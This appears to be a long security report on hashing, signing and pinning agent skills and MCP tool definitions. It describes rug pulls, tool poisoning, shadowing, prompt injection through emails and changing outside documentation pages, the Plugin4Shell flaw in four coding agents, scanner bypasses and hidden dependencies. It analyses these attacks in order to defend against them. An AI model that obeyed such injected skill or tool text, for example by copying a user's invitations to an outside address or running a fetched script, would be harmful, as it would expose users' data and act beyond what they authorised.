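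5. At installation, the user's software computes `d` again from the files it received and checks the signature. If the user approves the skill, the software stores the fingerprint with the approval.
6. Before each use, the software computes the fingerprint once more and compares it with the stored one. It should then load the same copy that it has just checked, because someone could alter the files in between.

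In the second step, the skill fingerprint described by the security company Gen Digital puts a separator between each path and its hash. Without one, a file named "ab" whose hash begins "cd" could produce the same text as a file named "a" whose hash begins "bcd", so two different folders might have the same fingerprint. The sorting also matters, because two computers may list the same files in different orders.

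The software accepts the skill if it passes two tests:

`H(current) = H(approved)`

`Verify(PK, d, sig) = True`

The first test compares `H(approved)`, the fingerprint stored at approval, with `H(current)`, the one computed now. The second confirms that whoever holds the private key signed this exact fingerprint. At installation there is no approved fingerprint yet, so only the signature test applies. Later, the two tests can give different results.

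| Situation | Does the fingerprint match the approved one? | Does the expected publisher's signature verify? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits the installed files | No | No |
| The publisher releases an honest update | No | Yes |
| The publisher releases a malicious update | No | Yes |
| A stranger publishes a look-alike | Nothing to compare it with | No |

Signature and fingerprint checks give the same results for an honest update and a malicious one. A signature alone doesn't stop a rug pull by the publisher, who can sign the malicious version too. Comparing an update with the approved fingerprint blocks both kinds until someone has looked at the change. Against a look-alike, a signature helps only if the user's software has a record of which publisher to expect, because a stranger can sign the fake and that signature will verify against the stranger's own key.

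### A calendar skill with two changes

Suppose a calendar skill has three files: its instructions (SKILL.md), a guide to time zones and a script that adds events. A user installs and approves it. Consider two later changes. In the first, somebody edits one line of SKILL.md so that the agent copies every invitation to an outside address. In the second, somebody leaves the three files unchanged and adds a fourth. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

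| | As approved | One line edited | One file added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 7c1e | b904 | 7c1e |
| references/holidays.md | – | – | 9d61 |
| references/time-zones.md | 52aa | 52aa | 52aa |
| scripts/add_event.py | e03f | e03f | e03f |
| Fingerprint of the list | 4f8b | c217 | 81d5 |
| Publisher's signature on 4f8b | Verifies | Fails | Fails |

The edit changes the hash of SKILL.md, which changes the list and therefore the fingerprint. The new fingerprint, c217, doesn't match the approved 4f8b, and the publisher's signature isn't valid for it either. The attacker could write a new list with the new hash, but couldn't sign it without the private key.

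The added file is easier to miss. The three original files still match their approved hashes, so a program that checked only the old list would find nothing wrong. The new file can still do harm if an agent reads it while looking through the folder or a script loads it. A strict check builds a new list from the folder's current contents, which has four entries instead of three and changes the fingerprint to 81d5.

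### Pinning a tool's definition

A tool's definition is a single piece of structured text, so a program can hash it. The program first has to choose which fields to include. It also has to put the text into a standard form, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.

jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, tested this choice on MCP servers in a small personal project. Pinning only what the approval window had shown the user caught one of eight test cases. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a tool's fingerprint as a hash of its description and schema (the format of its inputs). Taken literally, that fingerprint would stay the same if the server changed the tool's title or its annotations. It seems safest to hash the whole definition, which costs almost nothing extra.

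Users can pin tools without waiting for a new specification, because their own software can compute the hashes. They also don't need the publisher's cooperation, as they would for a signature. *mcpseal*, a small free program on PyPI, records a hash of each approved tool's name, description and input format in a file that a team can keep with its code. It then sits between the application and its servers and blocks any tool whose description or input format has changed.

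Hashing a tool's definition doesn't cover the code behind it. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the user has no copy of the code to hash.

### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes, using a format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed for signing AI models. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is a separate file at the top of the skill's folder. By default it covers everything else in the folder, including scripts and reference files. To check the signature, a user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, which connects the public key to the company.

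The strict check fails if someone has added a file since NVIDIA signed the folder, as in the calendar example. A user can turn on an option that ignores unsigned files, which would let the added file through. NVIDIA recommends the strict check in production unless there is a documented reason to allow additions.

NVIDIA also recommends repeating the check after any local change. The check will fail even after a sensible change, such as adding a company's office hours to the calendar skill, because NVIDIA never signed the altered version. The user then has to drop the edit or rely on their own hash.

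In NVIDIA's process, publishers scan the skill, deal with the findings and write a description of its purpose and risks before signing the exact folder they will release. NVIDIA describes signing as a way to check "whether what shipped is what was reviewed". The documentation shows how to run the check but reports no tests of it against attackers. The underlying cryptography is well established, but it is less certain that users will run the check and obtain the right certificate.

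### ETDI for MCP tools

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which would add signatures to MCP and tie each approval to a specific version of a tool. A provider signs each tool's whole definition, which includes its name, description, input and output formats, version number and the permissions it needs. Any change to the definition requires a new version with a new signature.

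When an application receives a definition, it first checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then looks for an earlier approval:

- If it finds none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
- If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
- If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version number is lower, the application follows its own policy, which may be to allow, warn or block.

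After an approval, the application stores the version, the hash and the permissions. It should be careful with a version number lower than the stored one, because an attacker who can't forge a new version may still be able to serve an old one that has a valid signature and a known security flaw.

The permissions give the user something concrete to judge. If the wallpaper tool's next version asked to read the Documents folder, the request would look odd even to someone who never reads tool descriptions. But the tool's author writes the list of permissions, and a signature doesn't force the tool to keep to it, so the application or the operating system has to enforce it.

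ETDI is weaker against the wallpaper example, in which the provider changes the code on the server but not the tool's version number. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including in the signed definition a hash of the tool's API contract, a document that specifies which requests the server accepts and what it returns. The hash would reveal a change to the contract. However, the provider could still change what the code does with the user's data without changing the contract, and the signed definition would remain valid.

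The extended version uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another. A trusted identity service gives each tool a token tied to the tool's version and permissions. Applications can then rely on a few identity services instead of collecting a key from every provider. The service can also withdraw a tool's token if someone misuses the tool.

Bhatt and colleagues support ETDI with a security argument and working code. They show convincingly that an outsider can't forge a provider's signature without the private key, but they ran no attacks against the system and didn't study whether users make good decisions when asked to approve a new version. The drawbacks they list include slower calls, key management, and the need for many providers and applications to adopt the scheme before it is much use.

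*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a rival proposal, takes a similar approach, wrapping MCP messages in a layer that adds signed tool definitions, signed messages and replay protection without changing the core protocol. Sharif submitted it in August as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one expires in February 2027 unless renewed.

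### Signed requests and transparency logs

Hashes of definitions and skills protect what the agent reads. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, protect what it asks a tool to do. Their "manifest" is a structured record of one tool request, not a description of the tool:

`M = (M_u, M_m, τ)`

`M_u` holds the parts the user can see, such as the type of task. `M_m` holds details such as the tool, the model and the access the request needs, and `τ` is the time. In one example, a model asks an approved risk-analysis tool to read and analyse a log of financial transactions, and the request is valid for 300 seconds.

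A separate program checks the manifest against a set of rules, such as whether this tool may have this kind of access, and rejects the manifest if it breaks any of them. Otherwise the program hashes the manifest and signs the hash with a key that the model can't reach. Another check verifies the signature before the tool runs, and the system then adds the manifest to a transparency log.

A transparency log is a record that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing an old entry would change the root, so an auditor who has kept an earlier root can tell whether the operator has since altered the entries behind it. Checking that one entry is in the log takes about one hash per level of the tree, or roughly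 16 hashes for a log of 50,000 entries. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on someone outside the system receiving and keeping the roots.

They also give an upper limit on the chance that an attacker gets a forged, replayed or altered manifest through:

`P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)`

Here `λ` and `κ` measure the strength of the signature and the hash, and at the strengths in common use, their terms are practically zero. That leaves `ε/T`, where `ε` is the timing uncertainty from clock errors and delays, and `T` is how long a request stays valid. With the example's 300 seconds and an assumed uncertainty of three seconds, the limit would be 1%. This term shrinks as `T` grows, even though a longer period gives a thief more time to repeat a request that is still valid. It therefore seems to cover only replays of requests that have already expired.

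Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system on batches of 100 to 50,000 manifests, using three language models to generate requests. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, even on small devices. They also inserted manifests that were expired, malformed, replayed or in breach of policy, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of them. Fixed rules ought to catch every such case, so the misses need an explanation. The published set-up still has placeholders where the signature scheme and the number of runs should be, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

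None of this tests the system against prompt injection. Jamshidi and colleagues say their measurements test how the system handles manifests, not how it withstands an attack from start to finish. If a hostile skill causes the model to make a harmful request that the rules allow, the program will sign the request and log it, and the log would help investigators afterwards.

Whereas this log records requests, a log of published versions could show whether a provider gives some users a special version of a tool. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol forbids a server from varying its list of tools between connections, except according to what each user is authorised to see. An application receives only its own copy of the list, so it can't check whether a server complies. If providers had to log every version, the application could reject any definition that wasn't in the log.

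### The cost of approving each version

If an approval covers only one version, someone has to approve every update. A user with 20 skills that each change once a month would have 240 updates to review a year, about one per working day. Most would be harmless, so people would learn to click "approve" without reading.

trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives a practitioner's view of the problem. Applications fetch tool lists only a handful of times per session, so monitoring them is cheap. Most of the alerts come from ordinary maintenance. A developer updates a server from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, its maintainer has reworded three descriptions, and the monitor raises an alert for each one. The hashes can't distinguish this from a rug pull.

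A program could ask the user fewer questions by asking only about large changes, but it's hard to decide how to measure size. If the calendar skill's SKILL.md has 200 lines, the one-line edit that copies invitations to an outsider changes 0.5% of the file. A program that asked only about changes above 5% would let that edit through but interrupt the user when an honest author rewrote the guide to time zones. An attacker could also spread a bigger change over several small updates. The program could prevent that by comparing each update with the last version the user approved, instead of the one just before it, but it would still miss the one-line edit.

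A better measure might be what the change lets the tool do. Bhatt and colleagues' security analysis comes close to this by tying new versions and fresh approval to changes in "security-relevant aspects", such as permissions and input formats. Their design is stricter and requires a new version for any change. The narrower rule would spare users many approval requests over reworded descriptions. But a reworded description is enough for a poisoning or shadowing attack, so the rule would not cover the text that most influences the model.

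An organisation can also give the decision to someone with more time for it. In MCP Hangar's design, an administrator approves each new hash for everyone, and the organisation chooses whether a mismatch is only recorded, triggers a warning or blocks the tool. The developers decided against trusting the first version the software encounters because they considered it a security risk, although it would have saved the administrator some work. They also let administrators decide how to treat servers that publish no hashes, because blocking them all would have broken existing set-ups.

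## Do integrity checks stop the tampering they are built to stop?

An administrator who approves a hash relies on software to enforce that approval. The software will catch every unapproved change if it checks the files that will actually run and if the hash function and signing key are secure, but each of these conditions can fail in practice.

### What a sound check needs

The hash function must make it infeasible to produce a second file with the same hash. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values. A computer that tried a trillion altered files a second for the age of the universe would try only about 4 × 10^29, so an outsider can't realistically match an approved file by trial and error.

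A skill's own author has an easier task, because they can prepare harmless and harmful versions together, search for any pair with the same hash, and submit the harmless one for approval. In 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, showed that this was feasible for SHA-1, an older hash function, by publishing two different PDF files with the same hash. Many agent add-ons come from repositories that use Git, a program that tracks versions of code and normally identifies each one by a SHA-1 hash. Git now detects files made with the known technique, and none of the rug pulls described so far needed matching hashes.

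A signature is trustworthy only if the publisher alone controls the private key. In the November malware campaign, the attacker used a stolen login token to add malware to 20 developers' repositories. A developer who keeps a signing key on the same computer as such a token could have both stolen. The publisher can revoke a stolen key, but this protects only users whose software checks for revoked keys.

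The software also has to run the check. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins come with no version pinning and no content hash. A plugin is a package that can combine skills, commands, scripts and connections to tool servers. A user who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the main copy of its code at that moment, so a malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Claude Code accepts a pin if a marketplace supplies one, so the warning probably applies to plugins listed without a pin.

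Even when the software makes the check, the check may not cover everything that runs. Red Hat points out that a skill may call a command, which runs a script, which contacts a tool server, although the user agreed only to an installation. If the skill, command and script are all in the plugin's folder, a hash of that folder covers them but not the server's code.

To stop tampering, the system must also act on a mismatch. If an organisation only records mismatches, as MCP Hangar's design allows, the agent still receives the changed description.

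### An experiment with signed tool descriptions

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured a signature check alongside other defences in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. Two of the researchers also worked on the system for signing tool requests.

The experiment simulated an office assistant with six tools for tasks such as searching internal documents, sending email and editing a calendar. Each tool had an honest description and a hostile one. The hostile versions were subtle, and typically hinted that the tool should use more information about employees than the task required. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 chose tools for ordinary requests under eight styles of prompting, in more than 1,800 runs. Each test involved a single choice of tool, and no tool contacted an outside service.

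The attacks were tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls. Jamshidi and colleagues proposed three defences:

- A signature check accepts a description only if its signature verifies.
- Vetting has a second language model read the user's request, the chosen tool and its description, then judge whether the call is safe.
- Run-time rules block calls that fit known risky patterns.

They tested each defence alone and then all three together. They also tested two common safeguards, a check that calls have the right format and a permissions check.

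| Defence | Unsafe calls | Blocked | Honest calls blocked by mistake | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 41% | 7% | 4.79 s |
| Format check | 34% | 43% | 9% | 4.86 s |
| Permission check | 31% | 46% | 12% | 4.95 s |
| Signature check | 29% | 49% | 9% | 5.12 s |
| Run-time rules | 27% | 53% | 14% | 5.51 s |
| Vetting | 22% | 64% | 19% | 5.91 s |
| All defences | 15% | 74% | 22% | 6.53 s |

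The unsafe and blocked shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because the model made a safe choice in the remaining trials and nothing blocked it.

Signature checking alone lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 7 percentage points, compared with 9 for the run-time rules and 14 for vetting. These reductions add up to 30 points, but all the defences together achieved only 21, so they must partly stop the same attacks. Jamshidi and colleagues report no run with vetting and rules but without signatures, so the results don't show how much signature checking adds to the other two.

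An average across several attacks is also a poor test of a signature. The paper lists rug pulls as the only attack that signatures cover, since a poisoned description can have a valid signature from its author. If the three attacks were equally common and equally successful, a perfect signature check would stop all the rug pulls and nothing else, cutting unsafe calls by a third, from 36% to 24%. The measured rate was 29%, so either the check let some rug pulls through or rug pulls caused less than a third of the unsafe calls.

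With all the defences on, 18% of poisoning trials, 11% of shadowing trials and 15% of rug pull trials still ended in an unsafe call. The rug pull rate should be close to zero, because a correct signature check should reject every description that has changed since its author signed it. The paper doesn't explain why the rate is higher. The changed descriptions may have had new, valid signatures, or the models may have made some unsafe calls for reasons unrelated to the change.

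The paper also doesn't include a result for rug pulls with signature checking alone, which would show how well signatures stop the attack they are meant for. For poisoning, signature checking alone raised the share of blocked calls from 41.2% to 47.0%. This increase is odd because a signature shouldn't affect a description that was already hostile when its author signed it.

Some of these differences may be noise. Signature checking appears to add 0.33 seconds to each request, but in the study of signed requests, verification never took more than 9.4 milliseconds. Something other than the cryptography must cause most of the extra time, and it may have affected the other measurements too. The paper's tables also disagree in places. Two of them list the same block rate for vetting, 63.6%, but one lists a false positive rate of 18.8% and the other 28.2%. The comparison of defences has no confidence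 intervals, so the seven-point reduction is only a rough estimate.

The paper separately reports false positive rates of 10% for GPT-5.3, 5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 3% for LLaMA-3.5. These seem to describe the models without the added defences, because they average 6%, close to the 7% in the table's first row. With all the defences on, 22% of honest calls failed, so the 3% to 10% range considerably understates how much the full protection disrupts honest use. In another comparison, the share of successful tasks fell from 93.5% to 78.4% with all the defences on, and to 91.8% with signature checking alone.

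Vetting probably makes so many mistakes because honest descriptions often resemble hostile ones. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 real descriptions from public examples and templates, and 24.5% contained phrases they considered risky. A signature check doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. In one test, the lightest edits changed about three tokens and led the model to choose the hostile tool 19% of the time. The heaviest changed about eleven tokens and succeeded 34% of the time. The defences blocked 69% of the lightest edits and 79% of the heaviest, whereas any of these edits would invalidate a signature made beforehand.

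All the hostile descriptions were synthetic, although Jamshidi and colleagues made some by altering real ones they collected. They left tests in working companies to future research. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that subtle wording can mislead these models and that combining defences helps, but it is weak evidence about signatures and doesn't test whether real products check them correctly.

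### Four coding agents that trusted the pin

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw shared by the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. When a marketplace had pinned a plugin to one reviewed version, the agents requested that version but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

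Suppose a marketplace reviews a calendar plugin and pins the version whose hash begins 4f8b. The agent requests that version, receives one whose hash begins c217, and records that it has installed 4f8b. The hash function is sound, and comparing the two hashes would have revealed the swap, but the agent never compared them.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss because a repository that hasn't been tampered with supplies the pinned version, so the plugin works and the agent's record is correct. To find the mistake, a developer has to deliberately supply the wrong version and see whether the agent rejects it.

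The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker could be a plugin author who turns malicious, someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, or the repository's new owner. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through repository takeovers, affecting 134,000 agents. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest and its review is thorough. AIR calls it "zero-click" because a user who has already installed the plugin doesn't have to do anything more. The new code then runs with that user's permissions.

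AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September, and the table shows the situation on that date.

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Fixed, according to AIR and Anthropic's confirmation to AIR |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; AIR verified the repair on 12 August |
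| GitHub Copilot | None | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | None | Google is retiring the product for most users and will not fix it |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code. After downloading the plugin, the agent checks which version is on disk and stops the installation if it doesn't match the pinned version.

AIR sells protection for agents and says that customers using its marketplace and filter were not affected, so confirmation from the vendors matters. OpenAI's is the clearest, since its public changelog for Codex 0.146.0 lists plugin version verification. The evidence for Claude Code is less direct, because Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR but none of the nine release notes for version 2.1.179 mentions it. Google's confirmation that it won't fix Gemini CLI also comes through AIR. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini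 CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported the flaw as an immediate risk to businesses.

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number for the flaw. Many companies find vulnerable software by comparing their installed versions with the CVE catalogue, which can't work for a flaw that isn't listed. The Claude Code release notes also gave readers no reason to treat the update as urgent. The missing check undermines GitHub's documentation, which describes a pinned plugin as immune to later rewriting of its repository.

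The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline is an estimate of how many agents had the flaw, not how many were attacked. AIR's claim that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem is better supported. The marketplace supplies the pin, but the agent does the download, so only the agent can confirm what arrived.

Users of the two unrepaired products can take measures that reduce the risk but don't restore the missing comparison. Digital Matters recommends controlling who may add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins refer to. A company could also keep its own copies of reviewed plugins, so that an attacker would need access to the company's repository instead of the original author's.

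Checking a signature against the files the agent received would have stopped an attacker who had stolen a repository account but had no signing key, though not a malicious author. If the agent had instead checked the signature on the version it requested and then run the version it received, the signature would have failed to stop the attack in the same way the pin did.

### Trials that nobody has published

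No published trial appears to compare signed skills with unsigned ones in real use. The nearest substitute, comparing companies that require signatures with companies that don't, would give misleading results because those that require them probably also choose their skills more carefully and restrict what their agents can do.

Researchers could assign users at random to one group or the other, but waiting for real attacks would take too long. Suppose one installed skill in 10,000 receives a malicious change each year. A thousand users with 20 skills each would encounter about two malicious changes a year, too few to tell whether signatures had helped. The researchers would have to alter some skills themselves, harmlessly and with the companies' agreement, and count how many of the altered versions ran.

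That count would need to include what users do after a warning. Software that refuses every altered skill gives little protection if users routinely override it or turn the check off. The trial would also need to include legitimate updates, since they cause most warnings in ordinary use.

Two smaller studies would be much easier. One would repeat the rug pull tests of Jamshidi and colleagues, changing only whether the signature check is on, and record whether each changed description had a new signature. The other would give agents a plugin, skill or tool description that doesn't match its pin and record which products refuse it. AIR's work covers plugins in four coding agents, but several dozen products now support skills.

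## Which injections pass a valid integrity check?

Hash and signature checks show that a skill's text is unchanged, not that it is safe to obey, so an agent program that refuses every mismatched skill will still load a hostile one whose text matches. For example, the backup instruction in Skill-Inject is legitimate at one company and theft at another, but it can have the same hash at both.

NVIDIA acknowledges this limit in its instructions for checking signed skills: "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." The signature proves only that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed.

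### Four cases in which the calendar skill passes

The calendar skill had three files, an approved fingerprint of 4f8b and a valid signature from its publisher. An attacker might want the agent to copy every invitation to an outside address. The table shows four ways to try this and the result of each test.

| Case | Fingerprint test | Signature test | Where the hostile text is |
|---|---|---|---|
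| The author was hostile from the start | Passes | Passes | In the approved folder |
| A thief signs a new version with the publisher's key | Fails for an update, doesn't apply to a first installation | Passes | In the new folder |
| The honest skill reads a hostile email | Passes | Passes | In the user's inbox |
| The honest skill uses an outside page or package that later changes | Passes | Passes | On someone else's server |

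If the author was hostile from the start, the instruction to copy invitations was already in SKILL.md when the user approved it, so 4f8b is the fingerprint of a hostile skill, and a pin keeps that version in place. The user might have noticed that the instruction doesn't fit the skill's description, but no program can reliably make that comparison. Li and colleagues explain that a program would need a statement of the skill's purpose precise enough to check against, which the description field doesn't provide.

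Someone who steals the publisher's key can sign a hostile version whose fingerprint is c217. A user installing the skill for the first time has no earlier fingerprint to compare, so the skill passes. A user who pinned 4f8b sees a mismatch, but an ordinary update would also cause one. Only the user's own review of the change can then stop the attack, and a valid signature may well make that review less careful.

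An attacker can also use someone else's valid signature without stealing a key. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes fake coding skills, reported by AIR Security in November 2026, that contained a genuine, signed update program from the text editor Notepad++. The program loaded a malicious file that the attackers had placed beside it. The program's signature was valid but covered only the program itself. Requiring the expected publisher's signature over the whole folder would have exposed the fakes, because the attackers could not have produced one.

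In the email case, nobody modifies the skill. It reads invitations from the user's inbox, and a stranger sends one that contains instructions for the agent. The user can't pin the inbox, because the skill has to read new messages. A signature on the email would identify the sender but wouldn't make the contents safe to obey. Whether the attack works then depends on the model.

### AIR's test with a changing web page

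In June 2026 the company AIR (also known as AIR Security) ran a test on real users with a skill that relied on a changing outside page. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill offered to build a promotional web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The published skill contained no set-up instructions and instead sent the agent to documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first, that address led to Google's genuine documentation.

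The maintainers of a popular marketplace repository, which held 156 skills, accepted the skill after a few days. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the outside page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

Nothing in the skill's folder had to change for this to work, so a user who had pinned the skill on the first day would have had the same fingerprint before and after the switch. AIR reports that every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into skills.sh. The harmful instructions weren't in the files the scanners examined.

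AIR says the test reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted the email addresses that came back, so the figure should include only agents that followed the changed page. If AIR counted accurately and removed duplicates, the figure is more informative than a marketplace's installation counter.

Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000 figure, the corporate accounts or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The Hacker News advises scepticism because AIR used the write-up to promote a marketplace it was launching. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that AIR announced the funding and a firewall for agents in September.

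The method has better support. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits had separately bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced AIR's test on GitHub and found the skill still public in the marketplace repository on 23 September, three months after AIR had explained what it was.

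### How many skills rely on outside text?

AIR's own survey reportedly found that 17,822 of 142,836 skills, or 12.5%, relied on untrusted outside instructions. Nobody else appears to have checked that figure, and it depends on what the company counted as untrusted. A broader count by the security company PromptArmor found that 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills include an outside package or web address. Most of those are probably harmless. An address becomes dangerous when the agent acts on what it finds there and an attacker controls the contents.

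That person need not be the skill's author. In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills that cited placeholder domains, which are made-up addresses used as examples. The domains now redirected visitors to scams. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, adds that the same domains appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub. The skills' authors presumably meant no harm. A reference can therefore become harmful while the skill stays the same, though the count doesn't show that any agent visited the addresses.

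A scanner can warn about this kind of reference. In May 2026 a Snyk audit, published on skills.sh's *ai-sdk* (2026) page, gave a skill a medium-risk warning because its instructions directed the agent to fetch current documentation and work from it. The warning was accurate, but the audit reported no other sign that the skill was malicious. Current documentation is also useful to an agent writing code. Blocking every skill with such a warning would therefore exclude legitimate ones. AIR's result suggests that it would also miss some risky ones, since the scanners on skills.sh passed the test skill.

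Publishers could instead copy the documentation into the skill's folder, so that the signature covers it. An attacker who later changed the website would then not affect the skill. But to keep the copy current, publishers would have to sign a new version each time the documentation changed, and users would have more updates to approve.

### Dependencies that no fingerprint covers

A skill's dependencies are the packages, other skills and online services it needs. Suppose the calendar skill's script installs the newest version of a package for reading dates. On Monday that is version 2.1. On Wednesday someone takes over the package and releases a hostile version 2.2, which the script installs on Thursday. The skill's fingerprint is 4f8b on Monday and Thursday, because the folder contains only the instruction to install the package, not the package itself.

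A lockfile closes this gap for packages if the installer enforces it. It lists the exact version and hash of every package the skill needs, including indirect dependencies. If the publisher puts the lockfile in the skill's folder, the signature covers it too. The installer then rejects a hostile replacement for a listed package because its hash doesn't match, and an attacker who edits the lockfile changes the skill's fingerprint. A lockfile doesn't work for an online service whose operator can change the code at any time.

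Few skills record even the basic facts that a lockfile would need. In *Skills Are Not Islands* (July 2026), Jia, Zhao and colleagues searched 1.43 million skills for dependencies. The format has no standard place to declare them, so they wrote a program that looked for evidence in each skill's header, instructions and code, then followed each dependency to the next. On a hand-labelled benchmark, the program scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added dependencies.

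Jia and colleagues found that 8.92% of skills depend on other skills, 15.48% on packages and 22.25% on outside services. Their figures are lower than PromptArmor's 52.1%, probably because they counted a dependency only when they had strong evidence that the skill used it, while PromptArmor counted any package or address. Most skills had names and descriptions, but few stated their dependencies or versions.

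A person who reads one skill may miss most of what it brings in. If the calendar skill uses a second skill for time zones, and the second skill installs three packages, the calendar skill depends on all three without naming any of them. Jia and colleagues found that skills inherited over 70% of their packages in this way, from both npm (the main index of JavaScript packages) and PyPI. The same was true of many dependencies that matter for security:

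- Between 60% and 78% of the security-relevant skills that other skills depended on came in only through another dependency.
- For axios, a widely used JavaScript package, the share was 98.01%.
- For MCP services with possible weaknesses, it was 93.10%.

These percentages describe where the risks are, not how many skills are hostile. Someone who reviewed only the main skill would have missed most of these risks, and signing that skill's folder wouldn't have covered them. The researchers recommend that developers keep a lockfile-like record of exact versions and source repositories whenever one skill reuses another.

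### Why withdrawal doesn't reach installed copies

Suppose a thief signs a hostile version of the calendar skill, and the marketplace removes it within an hour. Copies that users installed during that hour stay on their machines, and their software still accepts them because the key, fingerprint and signature still match.

Reaching those copies requires revocation, in which somebody publishes a list of withdrawn skills or keys, and the user's software fetches the list and refuses anything on it. NVIDIA's published check does not take a list of withdrawn skills as input.

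Deciding what the list should contain is also hard. A list of names would block the wrong skills, since Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other. A list of fingerprints would block the exact malicious version but miss a copy with one character changed. A list of keys would block everything signed with the stolen key, including legitimate versions signed before the theft, unless a trusted timestamp showed which signatures were older.

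Li and colleagues point out that removed skills also survive in other people's repositories. Jia's team found and reported copies of a known malicious skill in an unrelated developer's repository. They also cite a complaint from Claude Code users that a copied skill loses the record of its original repository, location and version. Someone with such a copy may read about the withdrawal and not realise that it concerns their own files.

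Revocation also can't begin until someone notices the attack, which took about three weeks in the July 2026 campaign. Even then, it doesn't undo what the skill has already done.

### What review before signing adds

A signature is more useful if someone reviews the skill before signing it, because users can then check that they received the exact files that were reviewed. Without the signature, a publisher could have one version reviewed and release another.

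NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* requires a scan, a skill card that names the owner and describes the risks, and a practical trial before signing. In the trial, agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, to measure whether it improves their work. NVIDIA doesn't consider a skill ready if it brings no improvement, however secure it is. Running a skill can also expose harmful actions that nobody noticed in the text, but only on the tasks that the reviewers try. Li and colleagues observe that inspecting a skill's contents can't reveal everything the skill will lead an agent to do across all possible requests.

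*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that works out which resources a skill could reach, without running it, and compares them with those the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that, within the model the program uses, a skill that SkillFortify reports as safe can't reach anything beyond its declared resources. The proof doesn't establish that the skill uses its declared access for the user's benefit.

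Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. The malicious ones came from ClawHavoc and from a research collection of artificial attacks. SkillFortify's F1 score was 96.15%. This score combines precision and recall:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

Precision was 100%, so the program flagged no benign skills. Solving the formula for recall gives 92.6%, so the program flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and missed 20.

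These results may not carry over to a marketplace, where about 0.3% of skills are malicious, compared with half in the test. In 10,000 marketplace skills, 30 would be malicious, and at the same recall SkillFortify would flag about 28 of them. The number of false alarms is much less certain. SkillFortify flagged none of the 270 honest skills in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate it would also flag about 110 honest skills, so four in five of its warnings would be false.

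Real skills are also messier than those in a benchmark. Unit 42 compared what skills across a whole registry claim to do with what they do, and found that most don't match their claims. The vast majority of these mismatches came from careless documentation, but a smaller group contained capabilities that looked harmless separately and combined into an attack. A program that treats undeclared access as a warning sign could therefore flag a large number of honest skills. Bhardwaj's benchmark gives little idea of how many, because its clean half drew on curated sources.

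Bhardwaj also reports that the part of SkillFortify that traces how information moves through a skill found no malicious skill that simple pattern matching had missed. Yet in the paper's introduction, Bhardwaj claims that combining the two methods reveals attacks that pattern matching can't detect. The high score on this benchmark doesn't show that the tracing helps.

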